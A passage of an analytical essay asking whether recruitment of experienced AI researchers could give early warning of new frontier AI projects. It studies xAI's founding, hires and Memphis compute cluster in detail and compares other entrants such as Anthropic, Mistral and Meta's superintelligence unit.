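# Hiring surges before fast entry into frontier AI, from xAI onward, and whether they could be detected

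## Why hiring might reveal a frontier AI project

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the best capability available at the time. Few organisations can build one, and a newcomer has to recruit people who know how, most of whom already work elsewhere. Can outsiders see this recruitment, work out its purpose, and act on it before the newcomer has a model to show?

Companies have a practical interest in whether hiring can reveal a frontier AI project. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a competitive model about two years after its founding, and it recruited from incumbent laboratories, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that were already training frontier models when it started. Several other companies have followed a similar route. A fast entrant is an organisation that reaches a competitive model about two years after being founded or restarted. To detect one, an outsider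 would look for a hiring surge, meaning an unusual number of experienced model-builders joining one organisation within a few months, compared with its normal rate.

If states one day agree to limit AI development, each will want to know whether another is secretly building a frontier model, and a burst of recruitment might reveal it. However, a state that hides a project will also try to hide its recruitment, which a company seeking investors has little reason to do.

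### What a frontier model takes

Training a large AI model means adjusting a set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Today's leading models have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights. Descriptions of training usually name three inputs: computing power (often just "compute"), data, and algorithms (the model's design and the techniques for training it). They leave out people, but somebody has to choose the data, invent or copy the algorithms, and keep thousands of chips working on one job. When OpenAI's GPT-4 was the leading model, a speaker on ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, said that anyone who wanted to do better needed a lot of money, compute, data and smart people.

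Chips come in many designs, so analysts measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets the unit at 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025. According to the same paper, they would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations at half of their peak 8-bit speed. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, required roughly four times as many operations, which would take the same sixteen chips about eight years. A developer that wants to train such a model quickly needs thousands of chips.

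Most proposals for monitoring AI begin with chips, and large clusters are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with as few as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about data centres with 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100.

Research needs far less hardware than a full training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, about half of which took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size. So a project could do much of its early research on hardware that nobody would notice. It would still need researchers, and if it had to hire them, the hiring would come before the big training run and possibly before the big data centre too.

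The main attraction of hiring as a signal is that it might come before chip purchases and so lengthen the warning time, the period between the first visible trace of an effort and its first competitive model. A trace is any record of a hire that an outsider can see, such as a profile change, a filing or a new affiliation on a paper. Whether hiring does come first has to be checked against the historical record. If a company signs for its chips in the month it is founded, both signals would appear at once and hiring would give no extra warning.

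### Why know-how might travel with people

The belief that know-how moves with people has good support among those who study how to protect it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at RAND, a US policy research organisation, examines how a laboratory could protect its methods from theft. It defines "algorithmic insights" as the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. As a measure of their worth, it reports that better algorithms halved the compute language models needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

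A model's weights are files, which a company can lock away on a few servers. A training recipe exists in code, internal documents and its developers' memories, and some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to pass on at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues were writing about theft and leakage, but the same facts apply when a researcher lawfully changes jobs. Even if she returns her laptop and her contract forbids disclosure, she still remembers what she learned.

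Part of that knowledge comes only from large training runs. According to Scher, practitioners report that many ideas that do well in small experiments scale poorly, so a laboratory has to pay for bigger experiments to find out which ones still work. Most of the compute that AI laboratories buy goes to experiments, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI. Someone who has already seen which ideas fail can presumably save a new employer some of that money and, perhaps more importantly for a fast entrant, some time.

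To estimate how many people matter to frontier AI development, Scher and colleagues counted the names that companies list as contributors to six models. The lists ranged from 168 names for Kimi K2 to 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, and the total was 2,708. Anthropic and xAI do not publish enough detail for such a count, and other firms may have capable staff, so the group estimated that the top companies have around 5,000 technical staff. Contributor lists are a loose measure because they can include people who did a small part of the work and could easily be replaced. David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, gave a much lower figure in a 2025 interview, saying he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant compute budget. Scher concludes that the number who matter to frontier development is plausibly in the thousands or tens of thousands.

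An analyst could follow 150 careers by hand, but following 50,000 requires software and a tolerance for many errors. Most of the job moves the software detects will be irrelevant.

People in this group do move between laboratories. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes laboratories hiring from the same small pool, and in July 2026 alone Google lost the prominent researcher Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic.

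There is some doubt about how much valuable knowledge people carry with them when they move between AI companies. *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, plays down the technical secrets of the big developers. It points out that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones by only a modest margin despite less compute and worse data, and that they disclose much about how training works. If that is right, a newcomer could learn a fair amount by reading. But the people who build good open-weight models are themselves experienced, and they keep some things back, including the mixture of training data. The post therefore counts against the idea that a few incumbents hold irreplaceable secrets, but it does not show that a team of novices could do the work from published material.

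A separate difficulty, raised in an Epoch AI essay, is that the spread of know-how probably does not make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, which remains the biggest factor in who can compete. Know-how does sometimes spread quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-structure system, within seven months of its release, and several laboratories followed OpenAI's first reasoning model within months. But researchers move towards richer laboratories as well as away from them. The RAND group similarly argues that a stolen recipe is useful only to an actor with the compute, data and engineering talent to use it. Hiring alone is therefore weak evidence of a coming frontier model, but it is stronger evidence when the organisation can also get tens of thousands of chips.

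### Verification, and who might break an agreement

Verification is how parties to an agreement gain justified confidence that the others are keeping it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) adds that this typically works by detecting violations. A government that slows its own AI programme while a rival continues in secret puts itself at a disadvantage, so it may refuse to sign an agreement unless it can check that others are complying.

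*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates the checking into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that the activity a state declares is what the state says it is. They also have to establish that there is no undeclared activity, which means searching for something that may not exist. Hiring signals are relevant almost entirely to this second task, the search for covert projects, meaning AI development hidden from the parties or bodies entitled to know of it. Scher mentions hiring only briefly, in a catalogue of 28 possible mechanisms, as something that financial intelligence might detect.

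He also distinguishes three kinds of actor who might break a ban on frontier research. Hiring would be much more useful for detecting some of them than others.

The most dangerous actor is a secret state project, a kind of Manhattan Project for AI. It would have strong security and perhaps its own hidden data centres, and the verifying authorities might not know that it exists. A sudden demand for scarce specialists could be a valuable clue to its existence, but such a project would also be the best able to hide its hiring.

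There would be little reason to infer anything from job changes at a known company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. It has all the necessary skill, but it is generally law-abiding and its location is known, so inspectors could work on its premises, review its code and ask for a staff list. The company's records might be more useful for showing who has left.

Scher expects academics and small groups with modest resources, some of them ideologically motivated, to make progress slowly or through some new approach to AI, if they make any. Half a dozen people who already know one another don't need a recruitment drive. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a determined intelligence community would most likely notice a large effort with many researchers and chips, but could miss a few researchers with ordinary hardware.

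### Four claims in a chain

The case for watching recruitment depends on four claims:

1. Fast entry into frontier AI requires experienced hires.
2. Those hires leave traces that outsiders can see.
3. Outsiders can tell the traces from ordinary hiring.
4. A state project could not avoid leaving them.

Each claim matters only if the ones before it hold. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the earlier ones, the chance of all four would be about 41 per cent. An investor or a rival laboratory that wants early notice of the next xAI needs only the first three to hold, but a government that wants to catch a covert project this way needs all four.

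The fact that successful newcomers hired heavily doesn't show that experienced hires are necessary. We would also need to know whether anyone succeeded without them, and how often a hiring surge led to little. The claim may also stop being true. Scher observes that most AI research now needs both human experts and compute, but that once AI systems can do the research themselves, only compute will be necessary. He wrote in June 2026 that humans remained important and that the balance was likely to shift substantially within several years. A project that used copies of a capable model to do its research would need to recruit few people.

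According to Scher, data centres and chips are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint. A change of employer does not show up in satellite images, so detecting one depends on paper and online records. People who change jobs create many of these records voluntarily and could choose not to.

Ordinary hiring makes the third claim hard to satisfy. Axios reports that more than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, but their moves did not create a new laboratory. An observer who raised the alarm at every cluster of job changes would raise many false alarms. An international ban might reduce this problem, because it would end much of the legitimate hiring. Scher guesses that frontier research effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative. A few specialists taking jobs together would then stand out far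 more than they do today.

The claim about states has the least direct evidence, since a successful covert project leaves none. Unlike a start-up, a government can staff a project without open recruitment by reassigning people already employed in the same country or organisation. Researchers at a national laboratory could change tasks without changing employers, and a state with influence over its technology companies might borrow whole teams. How well this would work depends on whether the country already has enough people with experience of large training runs. A state with a strong AI industry might need no outside hires, while one without would probably have to look abroad.

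## How xAI reached a competitive model in two years

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018. On 9 March 2023 he registered a new company, X.AI, in Nevada. It released Grok-3 in February 2025, 23 months later, and the model topped a leaderboard that ranks chatbots by users' votes. Journalists follow Musk closely and reported many of the company's steps toward Grok-3 within weeks, so xAI is a good case for measuring how much warning an outsider could have had.

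### Eleven founders

Musk began recruiting before xAI existed. On 27 February 2023 The Information, a technology news site, reported that he had spent recent weeks approaching AI researchers about a new laboratory to rival ChatGPT. Its sources were two people with direct knowledge of the effort and a third who had heard about the conversations. The site also named Musk's choice to lead the laboratory, Igor Babuschkin, who had recently left DeepMind and specialised in the kind of model behind chatbots. In an interview with the site, Babuschkin described the work as still in its infancy (Prakash, 2023, *Elon Musk is working on a rival to the ‘woke’ A.I. company*).

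xAI announced a team of Musk and eleven other men on its website on 12 July 2023. The table shows where those eleven had worked before and when each left xAI. The employment histories come mainly from *xAI org chart* (Beltran, 2023), a staff list for Fortune magazine, and *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft* (Metz and McBride, 2023). The departure dates come from Observer (2026) and La Nouvelle Tribune (2026).

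| Founder | Earlier employers | Left xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Igor Babuschkin | DeepMind, OpenAI | July or August 2025 |
| Manuel Kroiss | Google, DeepMind | March 2026 |
| Yuhuai (Tony) Wu | Google | February 2026 |
| Christian Szegedy | Google | February 2025 |
| Toby Pohlen | Google DeepMind | February or March 2026 |
| Zihang Dai | Google | February or March 2026 |
| Guodong Zhang | University of Toronto, DeepMind | February or March 2026 |
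| Jimmy Ba | University of Toronto | February 2026 |
| Kyle Kosic | OpenAI | April 2024 |
| Greg Yang | Microsoft Research | January 2026 |
| Ross Nordeen | Tesla | March 2026 |

At least seven of the eleven founders had been on staff at an incumbent laboratory, six at Google or DeepMind and one, Kosic, at OpenAI. Zhang may be an eighth. Beltran lists him as a former DeepMind research scientist, but Metz and McBride describe him as a Toronto academic who had interned at DeepMind.

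They also covered several of the jobs a laboratory needs done. Ba had co-written the 2014 paper on Adam, a method for adjusting a model's weights during training, and Wu went on to lead xAI's work on reasoning. Kosic ran the engineering infrastructure, and Nordeen managed technical programmes, as he had at Tesla.

### From Grok-1 to Grok-3

xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023), dated 3 November 2023, introduced the first model less than four months after the company announced itself. The team had first trained a prototype with 33 billion weights and then spent two months improving on it. The post gives no headcount but refers to a "small team size".

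Grok-1 was respectable but some way behind the best models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, it scored 73 per cent, compared with 70 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and 86 for GPT-4. xAI ran these comparisons itself and acknowledged that test questions on the web might have leaked into its training data. It therefore graded the models by hand on a Hungarian school mathematics exam that had appeared after it collected the data. Grok-1 scored 59 per cent, Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 55 and GPT-4 scored 68. Fortune (2023) noted that it was unclear whether anyone independent had verified the results. But xAI had little reason to understate its own model's performance, so its report that GPT-4 did better is fairly good evidence that xAI had not reached the frontier in 2023.

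Grok-2 followed on 13 August 2024, according to Jon Peddie Research, a firm that studies the graphics-chip market. xAI claimed that the model's reasoning was state-of-the-art.

xAI launched Grok-3 in mid-February 2025. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) puts the model's training compute at ten times that of "previous state-of-the-art models" but doesn't name them, so the multiple can't be converted into a number of operations. The hardware allows a rough estimate. At full 16-bit speed, 100,000 H100s could perform about 8.5 × 10²⁴ operations a day, though real training runs are much slower. If xAI achieved 40 per cent of full speed for 90 days, the total would be about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, some 75 times what DeepSeek-R1 required. Both figures are assumptions. The run could have lasted up to five and a half months, the time between the cluster's start and the launch, and xAI may have used more chips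 towards the end.

Two sources outside xAI offer evidence on whether Grok-3 was competitive. *The AI Arms Race* (Seitz, 2025), written the week after the launch, reports that Grok-3 took first place on the user-ranking leaderboard. User votes measure which answers people like, so a model can win them without being the best at difficult work, which benchmarks measure better. Epoch AI's *Grok-3 mini* gives the smaller version of the model 140 points on an index that combines more than 42 benchmarks. Epoch scores OpenAI's o1, the leading model of December 2024, at about 142 and the original GPT-4 at about 126.

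A small version of Grok-3 was therefore close to the leaders at about the time of its release. The full model was presumably at least as good, although Axios' *Elon Musk unveils Grok 3 chatbot* (2025) reports that its reasoning mode was a beta that xAI was still training. This is enough to call xAI competitive in February 2025, but the evidence that Grok-3 was the best model in the world is much weaker.

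### The cluster in Memphis

xAI trained Grok-3 in a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, which it calls Colossus. In early September 2024 Musk announced that 100,000 H100s had started work there over the weekend and that the job had taken 122 days "from start to finish". Fortune (2024) described it as more chips than any other single AI cluster had. According to xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, others had told the company to expect 24 months.

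The 122 days are the company's own figure and do not include constructing a building. The Greater Memphis Chamber's *VELOCITY MEETS POTENCY* (2024), a press release from the city's business association, describes xAI's plan to move into a former factory, and the head of the local utility praised the reuse of the factory's existing connections. According to Nvidia, training began 19 days after the first rack of chips arrived.

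xAI says it then doubled the cluster to 200,000 chips in another 92 days. If that work began as soon as the first phase ended, it finished in early December 2024, more than two months before Grok-3 came out. The company's page gives a second figure of 180,000 for the same cluster, so the round number may be generous. Eliahou Ontiveros (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 1*, describes the site in September 2025 as holding about 200,000 H100 and H200 chips and about 30,000 of the newer GB200 type, and drawing roughly 300 megawatts. Local reporters had by then learned of plans for far more. The Daily Memphian's *Elon Musk’s xAI poised to invest billions of dollars in Memphis supercomputer* (2024) quotes xAI's top manager in the city on an expansion to as many as a million chips.

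### What outsiders could see, and when

The first trace was a report in The Information, published ten days before Musk registered the company. It contained one name, Babuschkin's. A reporter could learn from his LinkedIn profile, as Prakash did, that he had worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI.

The registration took longer to notice. Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI* reports that the filing was dated 9 March and listed Musk as sole director. According to Dawn's *Elon Musk forms artificial intelligence company* (2023), the documents surfaced on Friday 14 April, five weeks later. Someone searching the Nevada register for new companies with Musk's name on them could perhaps have found it sooner.

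The first reports of chip purchases also came in April. Business Insider, citing sources, reported that Musk had bought about 10,000 graphics processors and hired two researchers from DeepMind. The Independent's *Elon Musk secretly working on AI project with DeepMind researchers* relayed the story, placed the project at Twitter, which Musk then also owned, and mentioned speculation that it was meant to improve search and advertising. The Financial Times reported the same month that he had acquired thousands of Nvidia processors for a new AI start-up. An analyst who had seen only the Twitter version might well have taken the project for an effort to improve advertising.

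Hiring came before chip purchases at xAI. According to Engadget's *Elon Musk reportedly bought thousands of GPUs for a Twitter AI project*, Musk bought the processors more than a month after hiring the two researchers. The press learned of the hiring only about six weeks before it learned of the purchase, so the hiring gave little additional warning.

Hiring compares better with chips as a warning sign if the chips that matter are those in Memphis. The city's business association announced the project on 5 June 2024, more than fifteen months after the report about Babuschkin. Counting back 122 days from the start of September puts the start of work in early May, so construction had probably been under way for a month when the project was announced. 3B Media News' *MUSK’S XAI TO BUILD WORLDS LARGEST SUPERCOMPUTER FACILITY IN MEMPHIS* reports that the association's head withheld the exact site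 at xAI's request, citing "global security concerns". But xAI still needed approval from a county development agency and from the Tennessee Valley Authority, which runs the regional power grid, and a local utility had to connect the site.

The table gives the warning time from each trace, rounded to the nearest month. Warning time is measured to Grok-3 (18 February 2025) and also to Grok-2 (13 August 2024), for readers who consider Grok-2 already competitive.

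| Trace | Visible from | Months before Grok-2 | Months before Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report that Musk was recruiting Babuschkin | 27 February 2023 | 18 | 24 |
| Reports of a chip purchase and two DeepMind hires | April 2023 | 16 | 22 |
| Nevada registration noticed by the press | 14 April 2023 | 16 | 22 |
| Founders' names on xAI's website | 12 July 2023 | 13 | 19 |
| Grok-1 | 3 November 2023 | 9 | 16 |
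| Fortune's staff chart | 20 November 2023 | 9 | 15 |
| Memphis announcement | 5 June 2024 | 2 | 8 |
| Colossus running | early September 2024 | none | 6 |
| Count of 40 former Google staff | August 2025 | none | none |

The two-year warning time is counted from February 2023, when nobody could know that the effort would succeed. A careful reader knew then only that Elon Musk wanted a chatbot and had found a good researcher to lead the work. In July, the list of founders and the reported chip purchases first made the project look like one that might reach the frontier. Counted from then, the warning time was about 19 months.

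Musk's fame also made these traces easier to see. Several newsrooms had sources near him, and a Nevada company registration is news when he is the director. A founder unknown to reporters could have hired the same eleven people with much less attention, at least until the hires updated their profiles.

Musk's actions in the spring of 2023 were also a small, early example of the problem that verification is meant to solve. In March he signed an open letter asking laboratories for a "public and verifiable" pause in the training of powerful models. He registered X.AI the same month. The letter was not binding, so he broke no agreement, but reporting on whom he was recruiting had already shown that his plans conflicted with the pause he endorsed. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the rival start-up Inflection AI, told Metz and McBride that he looked "a little bit askance" at signing a pause while trying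 to speed up one's own effort.

### Was it a hiring surge?

A hiring surge is an increase over an organisation's normal rate of hiring, and a new company has no such rate. An analyst could call xAI's founding a surge only by setting a threshold in absolute numbers. xAI took on eleven people in about half a year, which would go unnoticed at any large technology company, and a threshold low enough to catch that would also catch many start-ups.

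The hiring would have been no easier to detect from the incumbents' side. Google credits more than a thousand contributors on Gemini 1.5. Six or seven departures from Google and DeepMind over several months would be hard to distinguish from normal turnover unless the observer already knew they were all joining the same company.

By November 2023 xAI had still not obviously grown. Beltran's chart for Fortune, which cites LinkedIn for several of its entries, names twelve technical staff. Ten were founders, and the other two had come from Tesla and Meta. The chart leaves out Ba, whom xAI had listed on its website in July. It covers senior people rather than all staff, so it cannot show how many engineers xAI employed. When Beltran updated the chart in 2025, in *The top power players at Elon Musk’s OpenAI competitor, xAI*, xAI did not respond to requests for comment, and she worked from news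 reports, filings and social media.

In August 2025, The Information went through the posts and profiles of xAI employees on LinkedIn and X and found at least 40 former Google staff who had joined since 2023. At least 19 of them were researchers and engineers who had arrived in 2025. Of the other 21, six or seven were founders, so at most about fourteen visible hires came from Google in the seventeen months between the founding announcement and the end of 2024, fewer than one a month. The true figures were surely higher, because some people do not keep their profiles up to date. But unless the count missed early hires far more often than late ones, the hiring surge happened mostly in 2025, the year Grok-3 came out, and probably after its release.

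On these figures, an alarm set to go off once twenty former Google employees were working at one new company would have gone off around the release of Grok-3 or later. xAI also recruited aggressively from Meta, Amazon and ByteDance, according to a person whom The Information describes as having direct knowledge of the company. Counting these hires might have set off the alarm some months earlier, but no published count gives their arrival dates.

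Total headcount would have misled an outsider even more, because it rose and fell mostly with the number of people who had little to do with designing the model. In September 2025, for example, xAI laid off about 500 data annotators, who label the material on which models train.

It was clear whom xAI was recruiting long before it was clear how many. In early 2023, someone tracking a few hundred people who had built large language models could have noticed that Babuschkin was leaving DeepMind to work with Musk, and by July could have matched several more names. Tracking headcount alone would have meant waiting two years. However, a list of names is harder to maintain than a count, because someone has to decide who belongs on it, and misjudging a few people could mean missing the signal entirely. Szegedy and Ba were well known, but Kosic and Nordeen, who handled infrastructure and programme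 management, would have been easy to leave off.

### Staying at the frontier

Kosic was the only founder to leave xAI before it had a competitive model, Grok-3. He returned to OpenAI in April 2024. Szegedy left in the last week of February 2025, days after Grok-3 came out. He gave that date himself, but The Information later dated his exit to May, so outsiders seem to have learned of it months late, as can also happen with new hires.

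SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI on 2 February 2026 in an all-share deal that valued it at about $250 billion. Six of Musk's eleven co-founders had left by 11 February, according to The Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (2026), and the other five had left by the end of March. La Nouvelle Tribune, citing Business Insider and TechCrunch for the last two exits, reports that Musk is the only founder still at the company. Some left for reasons unrelated to the company's fortunes, such as Yang, who left because of Lyme disease. On 13 March Musk wrote that xAI had not been built right the first time and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations.

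The departures extended beyond the founders. Infobae's *SpaceX despidió a unas 60 personas del equipo que crea videos* (2026) cites a May report that more than 50 researchers and engineers had left since the merger, including the people in charge of coding and of Grok's voice. At least 11 had gone to Meta and at least seven to Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by a former OpenAI executive. xAI had drawn its founders from Google and OpenAI three years earlier, and other companies were now hiring experienced staff from xAI.

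The sequence of events does not show whether xAI fell behind because these people left. In January 2026, before most of the founders had left, Grok's website had only 3.4 per cent of the world's chatbot traffic, against 64.5 per cent for ChatGPT. Traffic depends on much besides the quality of the model, but the gap suggests that xAI's trouble began before most of the departures. Researchers may also have left because the company was falling behind. We can say with some confidence only that the group that brought xAI to the frontier did not keep it there.

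Musk responded by buying a team. Cursor made a popular AI coding tool, and Grok was weak at coding. xAI's own programmers often used Anthropic's Claude, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026). By late March 2026 xAI had hired two senior Cursor engineers, Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg. In April SpaceX announced a partnership with Cursor that included an option to buy it. SpaceX announced the purchase in June and closed the $60 billion deal around 15 August. Once again two named hires came before the larger move, although few observers would have predicted a takeover from them.

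A purchase of this kind transfers a whole workforce at once, and a monitor that looks for individual job changes could easily misread it. Some of the transferred staff may also leave. Pearl, drawing on The Information, reports that 45 Cursor staff had left since April, though new hiring raised the total headcount.

Most of the evidence on where Grok stood in late 2026 comes from Musk. In August he told Cursor's staff that xAI had "fallen behind" and needed to catch up. That month, according to a New York Times report described in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026), he also renamed an engineers' group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete" and shared data showing that SpaceX's AI development trailed its competitors'. Neither remark is a benchmark, and Musk may have exaggerated the problem to make his staff work harder. But both remarks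 fit the company's actions, since it bought Cursor for $60 billion to catch up and narrowed its range in the autumn.

The narrowing reached the video team in November, when SpaceX laid off around 60 people who worked on Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, according to The Information's *Elon Musk's AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. Infobae adds that a small group stayed to maintain the product and that management was now prioritizing coding tools and an AI assistant. The layoffs are weak evidence of decline, since OpenAI also gave up its video tool in 2026 because of the computing cost.

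Computing power no longer held the company back. By late 2026 SpaceX was renting capacity to Anthropic and Google, both competitors of Grok. Google's payments were set at $920 million a month from October, according to a June 2026 regulatory filing. xAI's rise depended on a cluster that few others could match, which fits Epoch AI's argument that know-how cannot make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. The later years suggest that a great deal of compute does not make up for whatever else a laboratory lacks.

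Musk could also draw on his other companies, which have long lent engineers to one another. Tesla staff "volunteered" at Twitter after he bought it in 2022. IBTimes UK reports that in the autumn of 2026, Tesla engineers moved from a project called Digital Optimus to improving Grok's core abilities. Such reassignments need not involve a change of employer, so someone watching LinkedIn for new jobs at xAI might never have seen them.

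## Other fast entrants, and hiring surges that failed

xAI was not the first start-up to reach the frontier by hiring from incumbents. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI more than two years before Musk registered X.AI, and since 2024 investors have put billions of dollars into new companies run by former OpenAI and DeepMind researchers. Some of these companies now have good models. One has shown the public nothing in more than two years, and another lost most of its staff to Microsoft.

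How many of them succeeded depends on how strictly we define success. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, uses a strict test. A laboratory passes if one of its models enters the top five of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a ranking that combines several benchmarks, or if credible reporting and at least one independent expert establish that it has privately trained a comparable model. In August 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI held all five places, so a newcomer just behind them would have failed.

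The table uses a looser test, requiring only that the model was close to the best publicly available ones at release. Months run from the first dated public sign of recruiting to the model's release.

| Organisation | First visible recruiting | Early hires and their origin | Compute | First competitive model | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | February 2023 | 11 founders, at least 7 from Google, DeepMind or OpenAI | 100,000 H100s, later about 200,000 | Grok-3, February 2025 | 24 |
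| Anthropic | December 2020 | A group from OpenAI, exact number unknown | Unknown | Claude, March 2023 | 26 |
| Mistral | June 2023 | 3 founders, 1 from DeepMind and 2 from Meta; others unknown | Unknown | Mistral Large, February 2024 | 8 |
| Meta's superintelligence unit | June 2025 | At least 16 by late July, 10 of them from OpenAI | Unknown | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 10 |
| Xiaomi | Early 2025 | 1 prominent hire from DeepSeek; others unknown | Unknown | MiMo-V2.6-Pro, September 2026 | About 20 |
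| Inflection | March 2022 | 2 of 3 founders from DeepMind; others unknown | Cluster of 22,000 H100s planned in 2023 | Inflection-2.5, March 2024, on the company's own tests | 24 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | February 2025 | Founders from OpenAI; total unknown | Unknown | None; first model in July 2026 | 17 to first model |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | 3 founders, led by OpenAI's former chief scientist; about 50 staff by 2026 | Unknown; tenfold increase announced in July 2026 | None | None after 29 |
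| Reflection AI | March 2024 | 2 founders from DeepMind; about 60 staff by October 2025, mostly from DeepMind and OpenAI | About 10,500 GB300 chips for one stage of training | None; first model in October 2026 | 31 to first model |
| DeepSeek | No surge seen | Mostly graduates of Chinese universities | 2,048 H800 chips for its V3 model | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 18 from founding |

### Anthropic and Mistral

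The first sign of Anthropic was OpenAI's announcement on 29 December 2020 that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving and that he and a handful of colleagues were planning a new project. Anthropic announced itself in May 2021, with $124 million from investors. It released its first Claude model to the public on 14 March 2023, the same day OpenAI released GPT-4, which was the stronger model.

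Anthropic finished training an early version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and chose not to release it. The warning time was 18 to 20 months if counted to the end of that training, rather than the 26 months counted to release. Outsiders can normally get only release dates, so the last column of the table probably overstates the warning in other rows too. A company under commercial pressure has reason to release quickly, but a government with a secret project might never release anything.

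Mistral was much faster. Arthur Mensch, from DeepMind, founded it in Paris in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, from Meta. By June they had raised €105 million without a product. The company released Mistral Large in February 2024 and, based on public benchmarks, ranked it second only to GPT-4 among models available through an API.

The founders' recent work probably explains much of this speed. Lample and Lacroix had co-written Meta's paper on LLaMA, an open-weight model that came out two months before they started the company, so they had just been through the process they were about to repeat. An observer would have had to notice three people to get eight months' warning.

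Copying Mistral would be harder now. FutureSearch estimates that a current frontier training run costs billions of dollars and requires computing sites of several hundred megawatts. In 2023 a good team with a modest budget could get close to the leaders, but the later start-ups in the table needed far more money.

### Meta's summer of 2025

Meta had trained large models for years, so its superintelligence unit was a restart. Reuters' *Zuckerberg's Meta Superintelligence Labs poaches top AI talent in Silicon Valley* (2025) links the recruiting to senior departures and the poor reception of Llama 4, which Meta released that spring.

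In June 2025 Meta put $14.3 billion into Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, to bring over its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and some of his team. On 27 June Meta signed four OpenAI researchers: Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren. Gurman and Wagner (2025) published their names a day later, citing sources who would not be named because Meta had not announced the hires.

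Zuckerberg then announced the team himself. Jackson (2025), in *Meta's New Superintelligence Division*, counted eleven recruits on 1 July: seven from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from Sesame, a hardware company. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* later put the total at sixteen or more, with ten from OpenAI. Wagner (2025), in *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist*, reported that by 26 July Zuckerberg had made Zhao the unit's chief scientist.

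As at xAI, the recruits had experience in several parts of model development. Jack Rae had been a technical lead at Google for pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from text. According to The Decoder, Ren had helped develop OpenAI's o3 reasoning model, and Yu had co-led its work on models that handle text, images and sound. Johan Schalkwyk, from Google, specialised in speech.

Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* lists 50 moves between seven frontier laboratories from January 2025 to August 2026, and 26 of them were to Meta. Eleven of the 50 took place in June 2025 and fifteen in July, which also makes 26, but some of those were to other laboratories. Software compiled the list from press coverage in a few minutes, so it misses moves the press didn't report and usually dates a move by when the news came out.

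Former Google staff became numerous at xAI only around the time the company had a competitive model. At Meta the hiring surge came first, and a simple count of researchers changing laboratories would have flagged the company by July 2025. Meta released Muse Spark, the new unit's first model, about nine months later, on 8 April 2026.

Meta did little to hide any of this, and its rivals had reasons to publicise it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in June that Meta had offered his staff bonuses of $100 million. It was clear without a monitoring system that Meta wanted a better model. The case shows that a hiring surge can be visible in advance, but we can learn little from it about surges that employers want to conceal.

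How much the recruits contributed is also unclear. Meta already had large data centres and a big AI workforce, and it might have recovered from Llama 4 without them. Muse Spark was not clearly at the top, since OpenAI and Anthropic held the top five places on the Artificial Analysis index four months after its release.

### Xiaomi and DeepSeek

Xiaomi, the Chinese maker of phones and cars, had the highest-ranked open-weight model in the world less than a year after it hired a well-known researcher from DeepSeek. But its first model seems to have come before the hire, which doesn't fit the pattern.

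Early in 2025 the Chinese press reported that Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, had offered Luo Fuli, a researcher who helped develop DeepSeek-V2, ten million yuan a year (about $1.4 million) to lead the company's work on large models. *“AI才女”罗福莉直播展示“钞能力”*, in the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻, adds that she was still considering the offer at the time. Xiaomi released its first MiMo model in April, but Luo confirmed her new job only in November (Ngo, 2025, *Chinese AI prodigy Luo Fuli leaves DeepSeek for Xiaomi*). She did not say when she had started (The Standard, *AI prodigy Luo Fuli joins Xiaomis large model team*), so by then she could have been at Xiaomi for weeks or for most of the year.

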